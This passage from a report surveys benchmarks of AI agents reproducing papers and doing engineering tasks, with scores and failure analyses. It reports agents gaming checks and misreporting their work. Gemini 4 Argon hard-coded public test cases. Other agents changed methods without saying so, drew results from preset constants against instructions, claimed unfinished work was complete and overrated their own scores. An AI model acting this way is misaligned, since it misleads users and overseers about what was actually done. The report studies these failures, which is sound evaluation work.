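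They also tested whether ideas or execution limited the agent more, by telling it the central idea of the missing method. The agent still failed to beat the baselines, and they conclude that execution is the greater limit. This is some of the most direct support for Zhu and colleagues' position paper. In one run, the agent correctly described a method that trains on artificially generated experience, but its generator never produced any. The store for that experience was empty at every checkpoint, and the final score was under 2% of the published one.

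The hint still raised average performance relative to the published methods from 0.39 to 0.53, and the share of sub-tasks completed from 26.5% to 56.2%. These gains are uncertain because there was only about one hinted run per task, but they suggest that the agent also lacked good ideas. Without hints, it kept returning to the same ideas. On one task, more than 20 runs all combined the same two standard techniques under different names.

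Garikaparthi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex on ResearchGym. These models are now old, so their scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. The more recent MLS-Bench also found agents weak at invention, so the weakness had not disappeared by May 2026.

### Beating human records at training speed

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The first record was 45 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the later improvements. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code behind one record and had to reach the next. The agents struggled to do this reliably, even with detailed hints. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agent recovered only 46% of the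 human speedup.

By early 2026, AI systems were setting records. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. Locus and Hiverge, two other AI systems, had earlier improved the time by 0.9% and 1.3%. Experts had already optimised the code heavily, and the systems could not have copied these improvements from a published solution.

The AI systems' improvements are also small. Before Aster's entry, competitors had made training about 28 times faster, and the AI systems had contributed only a few percent. Aster saved its 1.6 seconds by improving how the program loads data from memory and by avoiding repeated calculations. Human competitors had found similar improvements, but they also produced Muon, a new method for updating a network's weights during training. A company later used Muon to train the large model Kimi K2.

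### What the measure supplies

Before an agent starts a Kaggle task, the organisers have already done much of the experimental work by choosing the question, cleaning the data and deciding what counts as success. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in real research, finding the right dataset and measure is often part of the problem. *FML-bench* (2025) adds that MLE-bench focuses heavily on managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning.

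Within those limits, a high medal rate is strong evidence of execution, because the agent has to write a training program, get it running, manage hours of computation and decide from the results what to try next. In one ScienceFlow run, where the task was to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent abandoned two unproductive lines of work, returned to earlier versions and reused models it had already trained. Its validation loss fell from 0.110 to 0.060, and its hidden test score also improved. Zhu and colleagues cited MLE-bench in 2025 as evidence that agents could not do this kind of work, but agents can now do it on these problems.

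A score helps less when the agent has to build something new before there is anything to measure. ResearchGym's agents could run the official grading program at any time, but they could learn from a bad score only that something was wrong. In one run, a training job stalled at startup and its log kept repeating the same line. The agent checked on the job for more than ten minutes, over more than 55 messages, without noticing that it had stalled.

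## Reproducing published research results

An agent reproducing a published result works from a paper that describes the method and reports the expected results, so it does not have to invent a method or decide what to measure. Reproduction therefore isolates execution better than ResearchGym does, although the agent still has to work out details that papers usually leave out.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) points out that reproduction benchmarks differ in how much of the original work they give the agent. Some supply all the code, and the agent only has to run it. By the end of 2025, agents could do this almost without fail. Others supply only the paper. Scores on those ranged from 34% to 93% in 2026, partly because some graders run the agent's code and others only read it.

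### Running the original code

CORE-Bench draws its papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The scores below are for its hardest level, *CORE-Bench Hard*, where the agent has to install the original software and run it unaided.

The CORE-Bench team tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold it used to compare models, and the model scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The team confirmed the second score in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

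| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, at roughly half the cost. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer in Claude Code, but that difference comes from a single run and could be chance. The team isn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The team had used the same scaffold for every model to make comparisons fair, but in CORE-Agent Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1.

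Carlini also found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of another run. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so even a tiny rounding difference was marked wrong. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight affected tasks. It also dropped one task because the code needed a dataset that was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

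These grading errors were hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%. The leaderboard gives a corrected score (95%) for this one entry only, so the scaffold's effect is the difference between the uncorrected scores, 42% and 78%.

Reproducing research is often harder than the tasks in CORE-Bench, because the benchmark includes only code that runs in less than 45 minutes and asks about only some of a paper's results. Even so, CORE-Bench no longer supports the argument for which Zhu and colleagues cited it in their position paper.

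### Writing the missing functions

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark that gives an agent a paper, its code with some functions removed, and the commands that run the experiments. The agent has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results that are each within 5% of what the original code produces. Kim and colleagues removed the numerical results from each paper so that the agent could not copy them. The tasks use 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated.

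| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Two missing, if chances multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models scored close to zero. Most of this steep fall is ordinary compounding, though Kim and colleagues see it as a sign of how much harder full replication is. The last column squares the success rate for one function to give the rate expected for two. Each model attempted at most 100 pairs of functions, so a shortfall of three or four points from that rate could be chance. Because of compounding, better models should improve quickly on the harder versions. An agent that got single functions right 95% of the time would get five right about 77% of the time.

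Debugging helped a great deal, but more than a third of the repaired programs ran and still gave wrong results. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that 29.1% of runs recovered to code that ran, and 18.6% ended with correct code. When GPT-4o had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and could not debug, its score with one function missing fell from 35.3% to 8.3%.

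When only one function was missing, models often did fairly well without seeing the paper, presumably because the surrounding code shows what the function should do. The paper mattered more when more functions were missing. The easiest version of the task is therefore closer to ordinary programming than to replication.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on SciReplicate-Bench, which also asks for a single function, scoring 39.0% compared with 36.5% on AutoExperiment.

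### How PaperBench grades a replication

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it starts with no code and may not use the authors' code. It has to submit a repository with a script that reruns the experiments. The graders run that script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

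An author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree of requirements that the agent never sees. The tree starts with replicating the whole paper, then branches into the paper's main contributions and increasingly specific requirements. At the lowest level, the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items that a judge can mark as met or not met: 3,674 on whether code looks correct, 4,076 on whether it runs and 566 on whether results match the paper's. For example, one result item is met if removing one part of a method lowers its score.

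Each of these items scores 1 or 0. Every requirement $v$ higher in the tree gets the weighted average of the requirements $c$ directly below it:

$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weights $w_c$ reflect a requirement's importance, not its difficulty. The top-level score is the replication score, and the benchmark reports its average over the 20 papers. Each paper counts equally in this average, even though one has almost a quarter of all the items.

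An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues use a language model, o3-mini, as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with those of human graders on partial replications of five papers, using the F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the items that were met and rarely passes the others. The judge scored 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code, whereas random marking scores about 0.45 to 0.48. It is least reliable when judging whether code is correct by reading it, which is difficult for people too.

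### The 2025 scores by type of item

| Agent | Code written | Code runs | Results match | Replication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent, 12 hours | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent, 12 hours | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent, 12 hours | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
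| Best human attempts, three papers, 48 hours | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

BasicAgent lets the model decide when it has finished. Most models stopped early, either claiming to be done or reporting a problem they couldn't solve. IterativeAgent removes that option and tells the model to work one step at a time. This more than doubled o1's score for writing code but did not improve its score for code that runs. Given three times as long, o1 wrote no more correct code, and its score for code that runs rose by only about three points.

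Based on these figures, code items also appear to carry more than half the total weight, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 21.0% in BasicAgent while earning almost nothing on the other two types. About 20 of its 21 points came from code that looked right to a judge.

The scripts agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. Replicating one of these papers takes an expert at least several days of work, so many scripts probably left out most of the experiments.

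For the human baseline, three people attempted each paper with access to AI assistants, and after a week only the best of the three continued. At first o1 was ahead, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. On the three papers with 48-hour results, o1 scored 26.6% and the humans scored 41.4%. Even the original authors' code would not score 100%, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

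### Grading code without running it

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version called Code-Dev. It skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the code items. To see how much this can change a score, suppose that an agent satisfies 90% of the code items, 50% of the execution items and 20% of the result items, and that the three types have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its replication score is

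$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 57\%.$$

In Code-Dev, the same work scores 90%. PaperBench's actual weights vary between papers and seem to favour code more than this, so the difference would be somewhat smaller in practice.

In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team listed PaperBench scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to a footnote, these scores are for Code-Dev mode, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The comparable figure from 2025 is o1's Code-Dev score of 43.4%, not the 26.0% that Zhu and colleagues cited, so the best score has roughly doubled. The newest models can write code that appears to implement nearly everything in a paper.

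Some of the rise may have other causes. The judge is different, and models trained after 2024 may have learned from the authors' code, most of which is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models they tested were too old for this to matter, but warned that it could affect later ones. The ranking is also doubtful, because Qwen3.8-Max does not come first in any of the other 11 coding benchmarks in the same table.

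A 93% code score is weak evidence of how many of the experiments would run, since Code-Dev and full scores had a correlation of only 0.48 across o1's attempts. The relationship may be different for newer models, which are much better at debugging, but Qwen's figures can't show whether it is.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports results that include execution for ten of the 20 papers, those that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data files. GPT-5.2-Codex did better on them than any earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI concluded from this and related tests that the model did not match a capable mid-career research engineer.

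A more recent result comes from ReproBAIT, a narrower benchmark in which agents reproduce biological AI models from published papers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, runs the benchmark. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that a variant of the model scored 85%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. These percentages may not measure the same thing as PaperBench's, but they suggest that agents can now do much of this work when the models they rebuild are of a familiar type.

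### Reproducing physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 30 computational papers from 11 areas of physics. Experts at Peking University chose papers that describe their methods in enough detail to follow, then reproduced each one to confirm that the task was possible and to provide reference data for grading. The agent gets the paper and instructions, writes all the code and submits its numerical results. A grading agent then scores the work, with accurate data counting for 60% of the overall score, correct code for 30%, and understanding the method and delivering all the files for 5% each.

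| Model and scaffold | Method understood | Code correct | Data accurate | Files complete | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 61.9% | 22% | 11.4% | 80.6% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63.2% | 19.3% | 8.9% | 84.2% | 18.5% |

Qiu and colleagues count a reproduction as complete if it scores above 90% on all four measures. No agent achieved this on any of the 30 papers, although each had three attempts at every task. An agent that could completely reproduce one in ten such papers would have about a 4% chance of failing on all 30.

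GPT-5.3-Codex usually understood the method and delivered the required files, but most of the numbers in them were wrong. PaperBench showed the same pattern, though the drop from code to results seems smaller on PRBench. On PaperBench, o1 scored about 42% for code and 1.4% for results, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43% and 21% on PRBench. The comparison is rough because PRBench gives partial credit for data that follow the right trend, and its computations take hours at most.

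Some failures were due to limited computing resources. The sandboxes had 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory, and agents often ran out because they stored every entry of enormous tables that were mostly zeros. A physicist would normally choose a more compact method, so these were partly failures of skill.

Agents also handled missing details badly. When a paper did not fully specify a starting point or a stopping rule, they tended to use the most common choice instead of working out what suited that calculation. In one task about quarks, the agent replaced the paper's formulation with a more modern one, then misread the paper's symbol *k* as a parameter from the modern version.

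Qiu and colleagues published these results in March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark shows that agents recently had serious trouble getting correct numbers even from well-described methods that experts had confirmed were reproducible.

### Training an agent to replicate figures

Falck and colleagues' experiment helps separate programming ability from scientific judgement. They trained a small model called Faraday to plan replications and supervise a much larger model that can write the code.

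The Replica benchmark has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. For each task, the agent has to recreate a hidden figure from one of the papers by running the experiment, with one hour and a seventh of an H200 graphics processor. The original experiment often needs far more than that, so the agent must design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. Another model, GPT-5.5, then compares the attempt with the original figure and can rerun the agent's code. It gives equal weight to five things: how similar the figure looks, whether the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment follows the paper, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted honestly.

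Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and can use GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex to write code. Falck and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks, using the judge's scores as the reward. On the other 68 tasks, from scientific fields it had not trained on, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. It won 73% of the time on the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

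The original Qwen model also had access to GPT-5.5, yet it did worse than any other agent tested. Training must therefore have improved how Faraday used the same coding tool, for instance in choosing experiments, scaling them down and rejecting bad shortcuts. Falck and colleagues also had another model rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times in response to its failures, but this helped little. These results suggest that a good part of the apparent execution gap comes from deciding what to run.

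The main doubt is whether Faraday got better at science or only at getting high scores from the judge. Falck and colleagues asked people who had doctorates or were working towards them to rank some of the attempts. The correlations they report imply that the judge and a person agreed on which of two attempts was better about 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two people. These tasks were unusually contentious, because Falck and colleagues had picked ones on which their judge disagreed with a simpler one. Still, experts often disagree about what makes a good replication, so a six-point advantage in the judge's scores is only moderate evidence of better science.

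In a second study, people preferred Faraday's work to both competitors' in 29 of 41 cases. That supports the judge's assessments, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show which agent people prefer on average.

All the agents did worse on recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less about these papers in training, and because the experiments used more computing power and are therefore harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, benchmarks made of well-known older papers overstate how well agents would replicate new research.

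### How code can run and test the wrong thing

An agent's code can run without errors and still carry out a different experiment from the one in the paper. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, using a system called ABE-Ralph. Before the agent starts, ABE-Ralph lists the paper's claims, data, essential components and measures. It then checks the finished work against that list.

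In 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers, 93% of the runs executed, but only 13 were free of faults. At least 15 runs therefore executed and still had something wrong with them. Some runs had several faults:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing | 16 | Tested one of three required configurations of an image generator and skipped the comparison with existing methods |
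| Changed the procedure without reporting it | 6 | Trained a model from scratch after failing to download the pretrained one |
| Replaced the method | 5 | Looked up exact matches instead of generating answers |
| Used a scale that reversed the finding | 4 | Found that simpler models beat the paper's method in a small test |
| Saved results under the wrong label | 2 | Reported correct scores under names the grader did not recognise |

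Yu and colleagues call all of these "methodological hallucinations", a term that makes the problem sound more deceptive than it often was. Unfinished work accounts for 16 of the 17 faulty runs, and a wrong label is a formatting mistake. The most worrying faults produce a plausible answer to the wrong question. They affected between six and 15 runs, and the exact number is unclear because the same run can appear in more than one row.

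A small mistake in a formula can easily produce a misleading result. In one PRBench task, an agent had to reconstruct a very short pulse of light. It left out a step that puts the data in the right order, which shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds. The program then reported almost no light in the period it was supposed to measure. A physicist would notice that the pulse had vanished, but Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause and seldom tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

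An agent may also replace a difficult method with an easier one. In a PRBench task about atomic nuclei, the forces on each particle depend on the positions of all the others, so the program has to keep recalculating the forces and positions until they agree. The agent used fixed forces instead. It got the overall binding energies and sizes of the nuclei about right, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the permitted error was 0.5 million. If the graders had checked only the binding energies and sizes, the replication might have looked successful.

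In other cases, the agent supplied the result the experiment was supposed to produce. One Replica task came from the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring and then uses them on new tasks. Claude wrote the skills itself, including ones that solved the new tasks, so the experiment no longer tested whether Voyager could learn them. In a PRBench task, an agent wrote most of a quantum simulation but drew its figures from a formula with constants it had chosen in advance, although the instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of such rules during long runs, much as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did on PostTrainBench.

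An agent's figure can also compare conditions that its experiment did not vary. Another Replica task was to test whether a model trained on materials at low temperature would still work at high temperature. GPT-5.5's figure compared two temperatures, but it had generated both sets of data with the same function, which had no temperature setting. Falck and colleagues chose these Replica examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they illustrate possible failures but don't show how common those failures are.

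An agent that scales down an experiment may wrongly conclude that the paper's claim is false. Some methods outperform simpler ones only with enough data or training time, so the simpler method may win on a small sample even when the agent's code and measurements are correct. Such a result doesn't refute the paper, because the experiment was too small to test its claim. Replica's agents have to scale down most of the larger experiments, so they often face this risk.

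Comparing the final numbers with the paper's catches only some of these faults. ABE-Ralph's numerical check requires that

$$\operatorname{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \operatorname{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \le \epsilon,$$

where $m_t$ is the score of the reproduced method, $m_b$ is the score of the method it is compared with, the starred values are the published ones, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. The method must therefore beat its rival if it did so in the paper, by reaching roughly the published score. A program that looks up the right answers can pass both tests without containing the method.

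Yu and colleagues also have ABE-Ralph check whether the code has the right structure and whether the procedure fits the paper's claims. They measured each check's contribution by removing it. The average score was 44.2 with all three checks, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the procedural check. The last figure is uncertain because scores varied much more without that check. But the order of the three drops makes sense, since the agent's shortcuts often changed the procedure while leaving the numbers looking right.

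## Engineering designs tested under conditions the agent has not seen

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks from the company Mercor, measures how well agents judge from a limited number of tests whether a design will work in conditions they never tried. Someone designing a new aircraft must make this judgement without published results to check against, which an agent replicating a paper would have. The agents' work scored about 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they could see, but they had expected a drop of only five or six.

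### How OWE-Bench scores a design

Experts wrote the 26 tasks. Each expert had a postgraduate degree in their field, ten years' experience, or both. Eight tasks are in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. In one, the agent speeds up MicroPython, a version of Python for very small computers. In others, it designs the frames of concrete buildings, trains a language model to solve chess puzzles, or locates a series of earthquakes.

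The agent starts with a basic solution, documentation and some example cases. It may use published methods but cannot download code, data or models. It has 4 to 18 hours to work, which is not comparable with METR's time horizons because those measure human working time.

When the agent finishes, the grading system copies its files to a separate machine and runs them on hidden cases. For example, in the building task the agent submits a procedure for sizing beams and columns, and the system applies it to ten buildings the agent has not seen, each 6 to 20 storeys tall. Keeping the hidden cases on another machine also guards against leaked answers like those in MLE-bench. The system scores the work by running the program, simulating the design or measuring its geometry, without using a language model as a judge.

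The tasks have no pass mark. Each has a baseline $b$, usually the result of the starting solution, and a ceiling $c$, an estimate of the best result anyone could achieve. The grading system converts a raw result $r$ into

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right).$$

In the aircraft task the baseline is 0.227 and the ceiling is 1. A design with a raw result of 0.545 therefore scores $(0.545 - 0.227)/(1 - 0.227)$, or about 41%. A design no better than the starting one scores zero.

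Some ceilings are harder to reach than others. For the concrete buildings, the ceiling is a design 0.37% cheaper than the best known one. In a task on filling cloud gaps in satellite images, it is the accuracy of a model trained on the hidden answers, which no agent has. In a chemistry task, it is a perfect forecast of 600 concentrations. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some ceilings may be out of reach, so a score of 50% does not mean that an agent is half as good as an engineer.

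### From a brief to 34 hidden flights

In the aircraft task, for example, the agent receives a brief, a working design for an electric aircraft, a catalogue of parts and the code for the autopilot that will fly the aircraft. It has up to eight hours to improve the design, but it cannot run the simulator used to score it.

The agent has to learn about the aircraft in other ways. It can measure parts with a limited budget of bench tests, write its own physics models, and make twelve practice flights. It then submits the design and its operating settings. The private simulator flies the aircraft 34 times, on three missions, varying the wind, how accurately the aircraft is built, and how its mechanisms behave.

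The 14 models in the study made 112 attempts at this task. One design, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling, and the average attempt scored 29%. Claude Opus 5.5 typically submitted its design within 20 minutes of its last practice flight, often with hours left, and explained that it could no longer check further changes. Stopping early had some justification, because some agents that kept working past their best design submitted a worse one.

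### Scores of the fourteen models

Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. The table gives average percentage scores for the top six models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring model from outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model | All tasks | Best of eight | Software | Physical engineering | Machine learning | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
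| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 58.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 43.2 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 58.4 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 45.8 | 29.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2 | 57.1 | 43.1 | 54.4 | 43.4 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 42.2 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8 | 51.0 | 31.5 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 9.0 |

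The scores are low partly because Cole and colleagues chose tasks that agents did badly on. They rejected a task if a frontier agent, over three attempts, averaged two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but the benchmark includes only 26. An average of 54.6% on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 would do on ordinary engineering work.

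The selection may also favour Fable 5.2 over its rivals. The difficulty check removed tasks on which GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did well, but not tasks on which only Fable 5.2 would have done well. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 10.4 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 17.1, and some of that lead could come from this bias. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same score. But Sonnet 5.5 was also left out of the difficulty check and still finished slightly behind Opus 5.5, so the advantage of being left out is probably not large.

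Agents score lowest on scientific computing, but this group includes the satellite and chemistry tasks, whose ceilings are among the strictest. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that agents are worse at science than at other engineering.

Without a pass mark, it is also unclear how many of the designs would be good enough to use. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports both scores and passes on 26 tasks in which agents design physical devices with engineering software. Across 11 combinations of model and scaffold, the highest average score was 0.474 out of 1, but no combination met the engineering requirements on more than five tasks. Ten of the tasks involve rebuilding a published device, and even the valid designs for these rarely performed as well as the original.

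Cheating had almost no effect on the OWE-Bench results. Language models read every run, and people checked each case the models reported. Together they found an attempt to exploit the grading or the task in 38 runs (1.3%). In seven of these, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for the functions in MicroPython's public test programs, and all seven failed on the hidden test programs. Eight attempts had earned some score. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which did not change any model's rank.

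The 1.3% rate is far below SWE-Marathon's, but Cole and colleagues used a narrower definition. They counted a run only if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the work. OWE-Bench agents also had less to gain, since the grading system used its own clean copy of the checking code.

### The deployment gap

In *SimuVerity* (2026), agents complete 101 tasks in Simulink, a program for modelling engineering systems, and the graders run each finished Simulink model through scenarios the agent has not seen. OWE-Bench also scores each submission on the visible cases, using the same formula as for the hidden ones. The deployment gap is the visible score minus the hidden score.

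Cole and colleagues could calculate it for 21 tasks, and it averaged 17.6 points. It was between 10 and 22 points for 13 of the 14 models, and 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The differences between tasks were much larger:

| Task | Deployment gap (points) | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to solve chess puzzles | 0.1 | Similar to the visible ones |
| Design concrete buildings | 3.1 | Similar to the visible ones |
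| Design an aircraft | 13.2 | Different flight conditions |
| Rebuild machine parts from drawings | 19.3 | Similar, but the visible ones come with answers |
| Speed up MicroPython | 25.1 | Similar to the visible ones |
| Shorten a record of database changes | 54.3 | Similar to the visible ones |
| Detect faults in bearings | 66.9 | Machines not in the data |
| Fill gaps in satellite images | 69.9 | Regions not in the data |

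The last three tasks in the table account for about half of the average gap, and the median gap is only 10 points. Two of those three, on bearings and satellite images, are designed to test whether a solution works on new machines or in new regions, where even a careful engineer would expect to do worse. Without these two, the average gap falls to 12.3 points.

Nine of the 21 tasks have hidden cases that closely resemble the visible ones, and on seven of those the gap is below seven points. The exceptions are MicroPython and the database task. In both, an agent can write rules that work on the visible examples but fail on anything else. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, made individual practice programs run faster instead of improving the core of MicroPython. In the database task, the agent must replace a long record of changes with a shorter script that has the same effect. Opus 5.5 stopped about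 an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain, but it had tested only patterns its rules already handled.

In 134 of 896 software attempts, about one in seven, the agent's work passed every visible test but scored zero on the hidden ones, so a user relying on the visible tests would have had no warning.

Argon's results on machine parts show that an agent can do well on examples without solving the general problem. Its best program for turning drawings into solid models rebuilt two example parts exactly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, the program gave a flange the wrong outline, scoring 0.14 out of 1, and replaced a bracket's leaning upright with a short, straight block, scoring 0.00. Argon ranked first of the 14 models on the visible parts in this task and seventh on the hidden ones.

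### What agents can judge about their own work

Cole and colleagues tested whether agents expected the gap by having each model read the log of its own run and forecast its scores. All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time but did so only 55% of the time.

The models expected scores to be 5.5 points lower on the unseen cases than on the visible ones, but the actual gap was 17.6 points. This error accounts for about 12 of the 21 points by which they overestimated their scores on the unseen cases. The rest came from overestimating their scores on the visible cases. The models made these forecasts after the run and without tools, so they could not test anything further. But 89% of the logs contained an estimate made during the run, and those estimates were 25 points too high.

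Agents in a simulated software company were similarly overconfident. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave them 101 assignments in which they had to find out the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. Their work failed the tests for 31% of the requirements they reported as completed. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

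Agents are much better at comparing versions of their work. On OWE-Bench, a randomly chosen attempt scored 25.8% on the hidden cases, averaged over models. Choosing the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised this to 32.2%, and choosing the one with the best hidden score raised it to 38.0%. Choosing by visible score therefore achieves about half the gain of a perfect choice. Within a single run, the version an agent submitted scored on average less than two points below the best version it had made.

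An agent can thus make sound choices while seriously overestimating the result. Visible scores are least useful for software, where using them achieves only a third of the possible gain. If several versions pass every test, their scores don't distinguish those that will fail on new cases.

### Why more checking did not help

Cole and colleagues examined 96 programs that six models had written to reconstruct parts from drawings or scans, and 88 of them checked their work by comparing the reconstructed part with the input. Across the wider set of reconstruction tasks, programs that made such comparisons had about the same deployment gap as programs that did not.

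These checks still helped. When the researchers disabled them in 16 of GPT-6.1 Sol's programs, hidden scores fell by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Visible scores fell by 0.47, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank even though the programs got worse, which shows that a small gap doesn't prove good engineering.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each of 192 finished submissions, for the building task and for a task on arranging a program's functions in memory, to two new runs of the model that had made it, with one more hour to improve it. One run received a neutral instruction. The other had to compare every change with the existing version on the visible cases, set some of those cases aside where possible, and keep the original if no change was better.

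Agents with the stricter instruction returned the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others. Hidden scores were no better with the stricter instruction (difference −0.1 points, 95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). The visible score stayed level or rose in 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse. The agents had followed a sensible procedure, but they could not detect the damage with the cases they used.

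Cole and colleagues also analysed failed attempts on the seven tasks where visible scores were the poorest guide to performance on hidden cases. In five, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on anything like the hidden cases. In a data-storage task, Opus 5.5 never tested its work on an unusual first batch at its full size of a million rows. Each analysis covers only one model, so it does not show how common these failures are.

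The experiment does not show whether a different instruction would work. The agents had to check their work against cases they already had, and the failures suggest that they should have invented unfamiliar ones. Being aware of the problem does not seem to be enough. In half of all runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were as overoptimistic as the rest.

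### Time limits and repeated attempts

Each OWE-Bench task has its own time limit, and Cole and colleagues also ran six models with fractions of that limit, such as a quarter (two hours for an eight-hour task). The table shows average scores in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | 1/128 of the limit | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
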